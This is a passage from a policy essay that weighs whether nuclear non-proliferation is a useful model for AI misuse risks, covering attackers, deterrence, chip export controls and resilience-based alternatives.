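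|---|---|---|---|
| States | Nine could destroy cities; a minority of the others could probably build a bomb | Spying, sabotage, repression, help with weapons programmes | Fear of retaliation |
| Organised criminals | Steal or smuggle material at most | More fraud, theft and extortion | Mass killing rarely pays |
| Terrorist groups | Perhaps a crude bomb, if they stole material | Hacking, planning attacks, help with biological or chemical weapons | Skill, secrecy and a place to work |
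| Lone attackers | Almost nothing | The same help, with nobody to share the work | Skill, patience and materials |

The divide between states that have or could build nuclear weapons and everyone else is nearly absolute. With AI, the difference is one of degree, because a lone attacker can use many of the same models as a government, though with less money and fewer helpers.

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays, gives a longer list of uses. Contributor Kyle Chan includes cheap drones that find their own targets and simulations of how a company would respond to an attack, which would let an attacker revise the plan beforehand. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, thinks the serious danger comes from combinations of factors. Biological design tools become most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised and materials cross borders easily, while a faked video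 does little harm unless it is part of an organised campaign. This helps explain the table, because an attacker who gains only one missing ingredient from AI may still lack the rest.

Criminals are the group most likely to use AI heavily, but they are the least likely to use it for mass murder, because they want to be able to spend what they make and already have profitable crimes that kill nobody. The risk of the worst attacks comes more from terrorist groups and lone attackers, and its size depends on what they want as well as what they can do.

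### Ability and the wish to kill

Amodei's case for worrying about individuals begins with an idea he takes from Joy, that large-scale killing requires both ability and motive. A disturbed loner may want to kill as many people as possible but can't make a plague. Someone who could make one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, discipline and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. Amodei suspects that the people most able to kill on this scale may even be less likely than average to want to.

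Amodei acknowledges that, in rare cases, people have had both the training and the motive to do serious harm. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs by post because he hated modern technology, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. Seiichi Endo, who worked on biological weapons for Aum Shinrikyo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but his attempts with anthrax and Ebola failed. Amodei fears that AI will guide loners who have the motive but not the training through work that only a virologist could previously do.

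Many terrorists have been fairly well educated, which seems to contradict him. He replies that nearly everyone who succeeds at a very difficult attack will be capable, even if capable people seldom try. That is right, so the record of successful attacks is weak evidence of how many less capable people would try if the work became easier. He points to school shootings, which require little skill and are committed by people without much of it. But buying a gun and using it the same day is very different from spending months in a laboratory.

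Amodei says the best objection to fears of AI-assisted biological attacks is that few of the people a model might help would carry one out. They might infect themselves, they couldn't easily choose their victims, and an epidemic doesn't fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. An attack would also take months of careful work, which requires more patience than most disturbed people have. In a footnote, he adds that mass murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common afterwards, without any new technology to explain the change.

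Amodei thinks this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none. Ideological terrorists, such as the September 2001 hijackers, will spend a great deal of time and effort on an attack. Advances in biology might eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would attract killers who don't want to kill indiscriminately. A rare motive "only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one when the chances are added up over several years and the millions of people who could attempt it.

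The reply is good, but it changes the likely attacker from an unstable loner to someone like the hijackers, who were organised, patient and supported by a group. If future attackers resemble them, the main concern is people who already have discipline and motive and lack only technical skill. There are far fewer of these people than angry people with access to a chatbot. Most terrorist groups also have a cause to advance and supporters whom a pandemic would kill, but Aum was unusual because it wanted something close to the end of the world.

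His footnote about fashions supports both sides. If killers mostly copy each other, an easy method could go unused for years because nobody has made it famous, but many people might try it after one notorious attack.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

Bostrom's thought experiment considers an extreme case of people being able to cause harm without expertise. Leó Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and using it in a weapon turned out to require fissile material. Bostrom imagines that it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in a particular way.

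Bostrom writes that "we were lucky" that making nuclear weapons turned out to be hard. If they could have been made from materials like glass and batteries, Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if the American government had banned research in nuclear physics, some of the physicists it dismissed would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments could then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but they would never have found them all. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed and people would have fled the rest. In his optimistic version, society survives under constant surveillance, with summary execution for anyone caught with forbidden materials.

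He uses the story to introduce the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis assumes that three features of today's world continue:

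- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things in secret;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems that need cooperation;
- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the few in the last item the "apocalyptic residual". He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

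The ease of an attack matters less if the attack is more destructive. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people could make a weapon with a year of work. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. A germ that kills billions after a single release would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one group has to succeed.

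Bostrom's claim about easy nukes depends on more than he states explicitly. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and killing that many directly would take nearly 9,000 bombs as deadly as the one at Hiroshima, even using the high estimate of its death toll. Bostrom argues only that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. That would be enough if they used much larger bombs, or if the flight from the cities and the collapse of trade caused most of the damage, as in his story.

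The economist Robin Hanson criticised the paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking and other means let small groups do ever more damage, although people often say this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person acting alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg found that an index of weapons' lethality rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But the heavier weapons required large support teams, and he saw no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

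The lack of a trend is useful evidence against the view that every new technology makes killers more dangerous. Old methods can still be among the deadliest. In 2003 a man used flammable liquid to set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. The lack of a trend is weaker evidence against Bostrom, who worries about a single invention that would differ from those before it. The atomic bomb was such an invention, and nobody could have predicted the destruction of Hiroshima from a graph of bomb damage up to 1944.

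Hanson also objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger government and surveillance, and that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government might prevent against an unlikely disaster that it might cause. These objections are stronger against Bostrom's remedies than against his account of the danger.

AI models don't create what Nick Bostrom calls "easy nukes", because they can't let people build nuclear weapons from glass instead of uranium. His example of a five-person team is a closer comparison. If a model lets such a team make a germ that kills billions, a few attempts could be disastrous. If it only helps them hack a company or make a poison that kills a dozen people, even many successes would fall far short of what Bostrom calls devastation.

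### A worked estimate with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic helps to show what this disagreement depends on. All the numbers here are invented, and none is an estimate of the real risk. The calculation is:

attacks per year = people with access × share who attempt one each year × share of attempts that succeed

| Case | People with access | Share who attempt one each year | Share of attempts that succeed | Successful attacks per year |
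|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 50% | 0.005 |
| AI users, with useful help | 100 million | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 |
| AI users, with little useful help | 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.005 |

The experts carry out one attack every 200 years on average. When AI is useful, a hundred users try each year and one succeeds, although each is only one-fiftieth as likely to succeed as an expert. When AI gives little useful help, the same hundred people try each year but succeed only once in 200 years. They then carry out only as many attacks as the experts, despite outnumbering them 10,000 to one.

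The three factors are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The success rate matters most because it is the least certain. The number of people who can use a capable model is probably known to within a factor of ten or so, but the success rates in the second and third rows differ by a factor of 200, and the available evidence isn't enough to confidently rule out either. The laboratory trial's 5.2 per cent doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because the trial didn't measure success at an attack.

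The share of users who attempt an attack is the next largest unknown. One in a million may be much too high for something as laborious as a biological attack, which is Amodei's best objection. If only one user in 100 million tried each year and 1 per cent succeeded, there would be one attack a century, still twice the experts' rate. The share may also change. If killers copy one another, it could stay very low until the first successful attack and then jump, so a long quiet period would be less reassuring than it looks.

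AI could help the experts too. In this example it can at most double their success rate, from 50 to 100 per cent, but it might also make each attack deadlier, which a count of attacks doesn't measure. An attack every 200 years that kills a million people causes an average of 5,000 deaths a year, more than an annual attack that kills 1,000.

Published forecasts also disagree widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses predictions from superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, and from specialists in the subject. In the scenario based on the superforecasters' views, the chance that an engineered germ causes human extinction is 0.0002 per cent a year, or one in 500,000. In the specialists' scenario, it is 0.0228 per cent, or about one in 4,400, which is more than a hundred times higher. These figures cover engineered germs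 in general, not specifically attacks made with AI's help.

The formula would be badly misleading for nuclear states. With nine of them and a one-in-a-million chance each a year, it gives a nuclear attack about once in 110,000 years. Bostrom points out that a few holders of a terrible weapon would not be alarming if so small a share wanted to use it. The danger is that ordinary leaders may have reasons to use it, for example if they fear that an enemy is about to strike first. The superpowers had built up about 70,000 warheads between them by 1986, and this did not require any leader to be a murderous loner. More holders increase the danger from rare motives, but a few holders can be just as dangerous in a bad enough crisis.

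### Retaliation against a hidden or suicidal attacker

Nuclear states have mostly relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent attacks. An attacker who weighs up the consequences should hold back if:

chance of identification × cost of punishment > gain from the attack

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a government would gain 10 from an attack and lose 1,000 if its victim identified it and retaliated. It should hold back even if the chance of identification were only 2 per cent, because its expected loss would be 20. A hacker who would gain the same 10 but lose only 100 if identified would go ahead at 5 per cent, because the expected loss would be 5. Someone who intends to die in the attack would lose almost nothing from punishment, so even certain identification may not deter them.

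A government has a territory, an army and cities that a victim can threaten in return, and radar can usually show where a missile came from. A terrorist group may have no such targets, and a lone attacker can live in the country under attack. Identifying such attackers also takes time. The FBI took nearly seven years to publicly name Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters, and some scientists still doubted its case. The Polish grid attack shows that governments can trace some hackers, but investigators can compare a state intelligence service's attack with a long record of its earlier operations, while a newcomer using AI leaves them much less to compare.

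Brookings also warns that a non-state attacker could make an attack look as if it came from another country. Chan suggests an emergency line between the United States and China so that each could explain itself before the other retaliated. If a small group could provoke two nuclear states into fighting, the harm would no longer depend on the group's own weapons. No one is publicly known to have done this with AI, and governments would presumably want strong evidence before starting a war.

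Threats still have some effect on non-state actors. Criminals want to stay free, terrorist leaders want to keep their organisations alive, and governments that shelter either can lose trade or territory. Records kept by a hosted model's provider may also help investigators find someone who misuses it. Threats are least effective against the kind of attacker Amodei's argument is about, who is patient, works alone and expects to die.

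### Where defence helps

If threats don't stop an attacker, defence may still limit the damage. Companies can repair flaws in their software, keep copies of their data offline and separate their most important systems from the internet. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage as AI improves. Defenders own the systems, so they can watch and change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour.

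In a project called DROMOS, planned as a four-week trial, the British government used AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. It has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. The total is less than 1 per cent of what hacking costs British organisations in a year, although companies also spend their own money on defence.

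The advantage helps only defenders who use it, and the NCSC warns that it is "not a given". A hospital with an old computer and no security staff gains little from a fix if nobody installs it. For the next few years, AI may well help attackers more than it helps organisations like this, even if well-run companies become safer.

Protection against nuclear weapons depends almost entirely on preventing their use, because hardly any defence works against a nuclear explosion. Missile defences might intercept a few missiles but would not stop a bomb in a lorry, and nobody could repair a city in time to save people near the blast. Shelters and medical care could save people farther away.

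An epidemic started by a biological attack takes weeks or months to spread, which gives governments a chance to detect it, isolate patients and distribute treatments. But the germ spreads by itself, and every part of the response requires many people to act quickly. Amodei therefore expects much of the damage to happen before the response takes effect. He is more hopeful about hacking, where he thinks defence might keep up with attack or even overtake it.

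### Why states still gain the most

Small attackers may see the largest proportional improvement because they start with so little. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to make novice hackers significantly better, from a low base, at tricking people into handing over passwords, but no better at moving through a network after breaking in. It expected the most capable states to get moderately better at finding targets, but still considered them best placed to benefit from AI.

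The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, said that only highly capable states had the money, training data and expertise to use AI fully in advanced cyber operations. They could adapt models or build their own to find unknown software flaws, while most other groups would have to rely on commercial or open-weight models. States can also keep a team on one target for years and protect its members from arrest, and they already have spies and stolen passwords for a model to work with.

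Part of this assessment is out of date. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, but in 2026 OpenAI's models carried out whole intrusions in AISI's simulation. The models also moved through the network unaided, a step where novices were expected to gain nothing from AI. States may therefore lose some of their lead in skill, but they will keep their lead in money, secrecy and knowledge of their targets, which an attacker can't get by downloading a model.

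RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* takes its figure from the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Constantin reports that the agency also considers China the state best able to use AI against such targets, and highly likely to intend to. The states' share of attacks could be somewhat too high, because Britain has fewer ways to identify criminals who leave no trace. Even so, the figure doesn't suggest that amateurs now carry out most attacks.

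States can also use AI to do harm that no small group could. Amodei worries that a government could use it to watch and repress its own people or to dominate other countries, and this probably worries him more than terrorism does. Dictators today need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, but automated surveillance and weapons might let them act without those people's consent.

He fears large actors when the risk is a seizure of power, and small ones when the risk is destruction. Seizing power requires being stronger than everyone else combined, so the danger comes from the strongest actors. Small actors are the greater danger for destruction because there are more of them, and any of them needs only a method that is harder to defend against than to use. The argument from the nuclear comparison is about destruction. Even if it is entirely correct, it could lead people to overlook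 a government that misuses AI while no one else has access to it.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack write that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024; cited from the version on the website of Stanford's CISAC). They think that single events, which the comparison has covered so far, are the wrong way to picture AI. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, and people might starve in countries that no bomb had hit. The blast is immediate and fairly predictable, while the effects on climate, food and trade would be slow, uncertain and hard to trace.

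They think AI is already disrupting society in a similar way. False information makes people distrust each other, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and mass-produced fake images and recordings weaken the public's shared sense of what is real. No single fake causes a catastrophe, and it may be impossible to say how much any one contributed to the disruption.

Some misuse does its harm through many small attacks. Britain loses £14.7 billion a year to cyber attacks, most of them too small to make the news. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports, gave help in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. A fraudster who uses AI to cheat a hundred people a week instead of ten would not appear in a comparison with Hiroshima, but thousands of them could do more economic damage than one spectacular attack. The worked estimate would also miss them, because it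 counts only large events.

Some of their examples are not misuse. For instance, a company that designs an algorithm to keep people's attention may increase polarisation without anyone intending harm. The image of nuclear winter is also awkward, because nuclear winter begins with a sudden, deliberate act. Scientists disagree about how large that act would have to be. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked specialists about limited nuclear wars that might stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, and whether such wars could stay limited when nobody can predict how leaders would escalate.

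Governments have more time to respond to slow harm, but fewer events force them to act. The damage from a nuclear explosion would be obvious, whereas people can argue for years about whether fake videos damaged an election or trust was falling for other reasons. AI could cause both slow and sudden harm. The same open-weight model might help thousands of people commit small frauds for years and help one group shut down a power grid in an afternoon.

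## Whether controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation suit AI

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by monitoring, guarding and refusing to sell fissile material. Several writers want governments to control the ingredients of AI in the same way, and Hatz defends this use of the nuclear comparison. But these controls depend on particular properties of uranium and plutonium. AI chips have some of these properties, and model weights have almost none.

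### How the nuclear controls work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It recognised the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and they promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and got access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, so four of the nine nuclear states are outside the treaty.

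Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check. The inspectors do much the same sum as an auditor in a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A store that opens the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 190 should close with 510. If inspectors find 509, either a kilogram is missing or somebody measured wrongly. A large plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, which is more than a bomb needs. The agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

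Nuclear material accounting can't detect material that a government never declared. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, many states agreed to give the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access. Exporters also limit sales of nuclear equipment and materials under common rules set by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. AI Frontiers' essay calls the whole regime "essentially an export cartel", which lets some countries have nuclear power while keeping others from weapons.

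These controls do not make it impossible for a determined state to build a bomb. They mainly provide warning. Officials often think in terms of breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could produce enough material for one weapon, and they hope to detect a diversion of material early enough to respond.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) think the non-proliferation regime probably deserves some credit for the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. That is fair, but Kemp and Robichaud give good reasons to think that most governments didn't want the bomb enough to test the controls. The record is therefore weaker evidence of how similar controls would work against people who badly want what the controls restrict. Governments also took decades to build the regime, mostly in response to crises.

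### Chips in the place of uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for uranium and AI. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills process it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns that into reactor fuel or weapons material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use them to train a model. Both chains are long and expensive, and a government could monitor each at several points.

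The parallel between AI chips and uranium is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The counterpart of uranium is the data that the chips process.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common; weapons-grade material is not | Factories make millions, but the best are in short supply |
| Concentration of supply | 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use item on the suppliers' list | A single company at some steps |
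| Detectability | Radiation helps to reveal it | Nothing distinctive about one chip; large data centres are conspicuous |
| Reuse | A reactor or an explosion uses it up | One chip can help train many models |
| What gets out | Designs, which need material | Weights, which need far fewer chips |

Chips look easier to control than uranium in one respect, because their supply is more concentrated. According to AI Frontiers, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Nvidia dominates chip design. A few governments could therefore restrict supply without persuading the rest of the world.

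The comparison is more mixed for detection. A customs officer with a radiation detector may find uranium in a container, but a crate of AI chips looks like any other electronics. Inspectors can also use radiation to identify the exact composition of a nuclear sample, which they cannot do with chips. Large data centres are easier to detect. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures and public documents to estimate that one Chinese campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. A frontier data centre may be easier to find than a secret centrifuge plant, if Kemp is right about how hard those plants are to find, but a few dozen chips in a rented room would be much harder to find than a data centre.

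An inspector also learns less about an owner's options from finding AI chips than from finding highly enriched uranium, which has few uses. The same chips could train a weather-forecasting model one month and a model that writes software exploits the next. Checking which model the owner trained would mean examining the computation itself, and Sastry and colleagues think current methods of doing this are too intrusive for states to accept from each other.

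Unlike uranium or plutonium, chips can be designed with locks built in, which makes them easier to control. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a government that improved the locks on new ones would eventually cover most of the chips that matter, whereas plutonium from the 1950s can still be used in a bomb.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ most at the last stage, between having a design or a trained model and being able to use it. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to make one. The Livermore physicists, for example, designed a weapon but had no material to build it. Running a trained model, however, takes much less computing power than training it, so someone with moderate skill who gets hold of the weights can skip the training that chip controls are meant to restrict. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to act before capable weights are widely available.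 By the end of 2026, it was already rather late to do this for models that can help with hacking.

The inspectors' equation can't catch a copied model either, because the owner's opening and closing stocks stay the same.

### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three ways Chinese companies have got round the restrictions: buying smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, and training on the answers of American models. AI Frontiers also cites reports of large-scale smuggling, though nobody outside the trade knows how many chips are involved.

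Renting chips abroad was probably simpler, because they never had to cross China's border. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying South China Morning Post figures, China had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in foreign data centres in 2026 and was on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

An American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to *BIS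 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass the chips on, although it exempts many American companies there.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly:

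12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H200 chips in the earlier estimate for running Kimi K3 have the same score, and 24 of them come to about 3 per cent of the limit. A threshold of this size makes sense if the purpose is to slow Chinese companies that train large models. It would not affect a criminal gang that rented a few servers to run a model somebody else had trained. The rule isn't aimed at gangs, since it depends on where a company is headquartered.

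The same rule removed a control on model weights, so American policy now restricts weights less, even as it restricts hardware more tightly. In January 2025 the Biden administration had created an export classification for the unpublished weights of some advanced models, as part of a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, and in November 2026 it formally abolished most of it, including the classification for weights.

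The restrictions on machines seem to have had an effect. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. China as a whole is less far behind than these comparisons of single sites and companies suggest, because its developers have also been using Nvidia's chips.

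China trails America by much less in AI models than in chips. It has a fraction of America's computing power, but has produced open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones, partly by renting and smuggling chips and imitating other models, and partly by using its chips well. Parekh depicts the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six, as renting, smuggling and imitation are cut off. If he is right, the controls will have lengthened the lead by several months.

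### The case for keeping AI from rogue actors

The fullest case for treating AI as governments treat nuclear material is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper relies on deterrence to restrain the great powers. Terrorists are harder to deter, so it proposes that governments limit what terrorists can get. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival powers could agree to do this. The United States paid to secure Russian weapons and material after the Soviet collapse because neither country stood to gain from a theft.

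Hendrycks and colleagues begin with chips, which they want governments to treat like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit, and cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still there. Owners would also have to prove that they had destroyed old chips. By timing signals from known points, a chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and new software could make it switch off in the wrong country or require regular permission to keep running. They claim only that these locks would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

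One argument for such controls is that restricting chips would substantially limit rogue actors, because the computing power used to train a model has a correlation of over 95 per cent with its scores on standard tests. This holds for a group that trains its own model, but a group that downloads one benefits from all the computing power its developer used. A shortage of chips then limits how many copies the group can run and how fast, but not how capable the model is.

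Protecting the weights therefore matters more for misuse, and their proposal is deliberately modest. They want AI companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorists, and employees who would leak a model on principle, from taking the weights. They don't ask for security against a superpower's intelligence service, which could take years to achieve and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. They consider public release more dangerous than theft by a rival state, since a state is much less likely than a terrorist to start an epidemic. They propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

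An agreement of this kind would be narrow enough not to affect most open-weight models, and Moonshot's attempt to reduce one dangerous skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it suggests that developers might be able to comply and still publish their models. But every country with a capable developer would have to consent, and somebody would have to decide when a model had passed the threshold, on which the laboratory trials and the written tests would give very different results.

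For hosted models, Hendrycks and colleagues want layered safeguards like those some companies already use, with looser limits for customers who prove who they are. They prefer legal liability to licences because good practice changes too fast for officials to write it down. They would presume a company partly responsible if its model helped someone cause great harm.

### Fixed capabilities and the chips in a basement

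Toner used this paper as her main example when she argued that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to misuse. She thinks controls on chips can work for what she calls a frontier target, such as limiting how many countries or companies can train the most advanced models, because that may take hundreds of thousands of chips, which governments can find. The same controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, and as the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, eight chips will eventually be enough to reach it.

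Supporters of chip controls largely concede this. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to regulate only specialised AI chips, not ordinary computers, and they accept that risky abilities will in time run on hardware outside the controls. They write that policy may determine when people get a capability, not whether they do. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but in the same paper they say that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution" to malicious use and gives society time to prepare. The two sides are closer than her title suggests, though they still disagree about how extensive a control system should be built to gain that time. Toner expects a system that tracks every chip in the world to become more intrusive and less effective each year.

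Toner leaves out an indirect way that frontier controls can affect misuse. Most people who misuse an open-weight model will never train one, but they depend on a developer who does, and that developer needs many chips. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all remote access to Nvidia chips. Anyone who would misuse Moonshot's next model would then get it later.

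The benefit is limited because American developers also publish weights, and the new rule doesn't restrict their chips. By Raschka's figures, if every Chinese developer stopped publishing, the wait would roughly double, from three months to six, and a new American release could shorten it again. Any government that wanted a longer wait would have to restrict publication by its own companies.

### Whether AI has an input that anyone can withhold

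AI Frontiers' essay makes a more basic objection. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get without them, and the essay argues that AI has no such "excludable" input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number that a developer needs. Restrictions also encourage customers to look for substitutes. They give the country that imposes them a temporary advantage, which it then has to decide how to use.

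The essay underrates chip controls at the frontier. Four years after the first controls, Huawei was still expected to produce a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power, and four years is a long time for a cartel to last in electronics. But the essay is right about people who only want to run an existing model, which is the case that matters most for misuse by small groups.

The essay also argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old one changes how other states treat it, whereas AI is useful by degrees. This describes AI in business or in an army well. It fits misuse less well because misuse has thresholds, even if nobody can say exactly where they are, and a model that has passed one stays dangerous after better models appear.

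The essay recommends modelling AI oversight on bodies that make widely used technologies safe, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, rather than on the IAEA. Such bodies work well with companies that want to sell a reliable product. But aircraft safety standards don't stop a passenger from bringing a bomb on board, and airports had to deal with that threat separately.

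### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into that separate task. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They reject non-proliferation as unenforceable and dangerous. The knowledge needed to train a model is already widespread, states can easily afford to train one, and criminals will ignore a licensing law. Like Toner, they expect enforcement to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper.

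Critics of applying non-proliferation to AI think it dangerous because it depends on a single barrier, the secrecy of model weights. If only a few companies have capable models, many products will rely on the same model, and a flaw in it will affect them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' staff would have the access that safety research needs. And if the weights leak, a society that relied on keeping them secret will have prepared no other defences.

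In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that non-proliferation can gain a few months at most. They point to earlier American attempts to restrict dangerous information. In the 1990s the government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the controls, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. They also describe fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defence.

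The history is useful, but it comes from hacking, the field that most favours their argument. A software company can run a fuzzer on its own product to find flaws before an attacker does, but no such tool exists for the human immune system. Even in hacking, a fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra went on to take over a whole simulated network.

They are less convincing when they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk because information about biological weapons is already online. In the computer-based trial, novices with a model did far better on biology questions than novices who had only the internet. The laboratory trial supports their argument better. They do seem right that restricting dangerous materials and equipment helps against every attacker, with or without AI.

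Companies that make DNA to order provide the clearest example. They can check each order against known pathogens and ask who the customer is. Kapoor and Narayanan want better checks, Toner includes them in her suggestions, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite such checks as a model for AI companies. This screening is also the closest thing in the debate to a nuclear control, because it guards a physical ingredient that an attacker can't copy from the internet. For a biological attack, the counterpart of uranium may be the DNA and the laboratory equipment rather than any component of AI.

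Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has a practical weakness. A president can restrict a handful of companies with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and water companies takes legislation, money and many agencies working together, which the American government is not good at. They warn that if it fails to do this, it will impose harsher and less effective controls. Some of their proposals could also make misuse easier. They count releasing open models as resilience because it spreads power and gives defenders tools, but attackers would download the same files.

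### What a few months are worth

Toner's alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer before a capability spreads. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have some dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it:

buffer = warning before the first capable model + time until such a model is widely available

A government can lengthen either part of the buffer. Testing unreleased models gives earlier warning, and restricted releases or modest controls delay wide availability. She supports both. If testers detect an ability four months before release and open-weight models match it six months after, the buffer is ten months. Delaying open-weight models by another three months would make it thirteen.

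Whether three months matter depends on how defenders use them. The invented figures below show the share of known weaknesses still open if defenders fix the same fraction of those remaining each month.

| Fixed each month | Open after 6 months | Open after 9 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| 1% | 94% | 91% | 89% |

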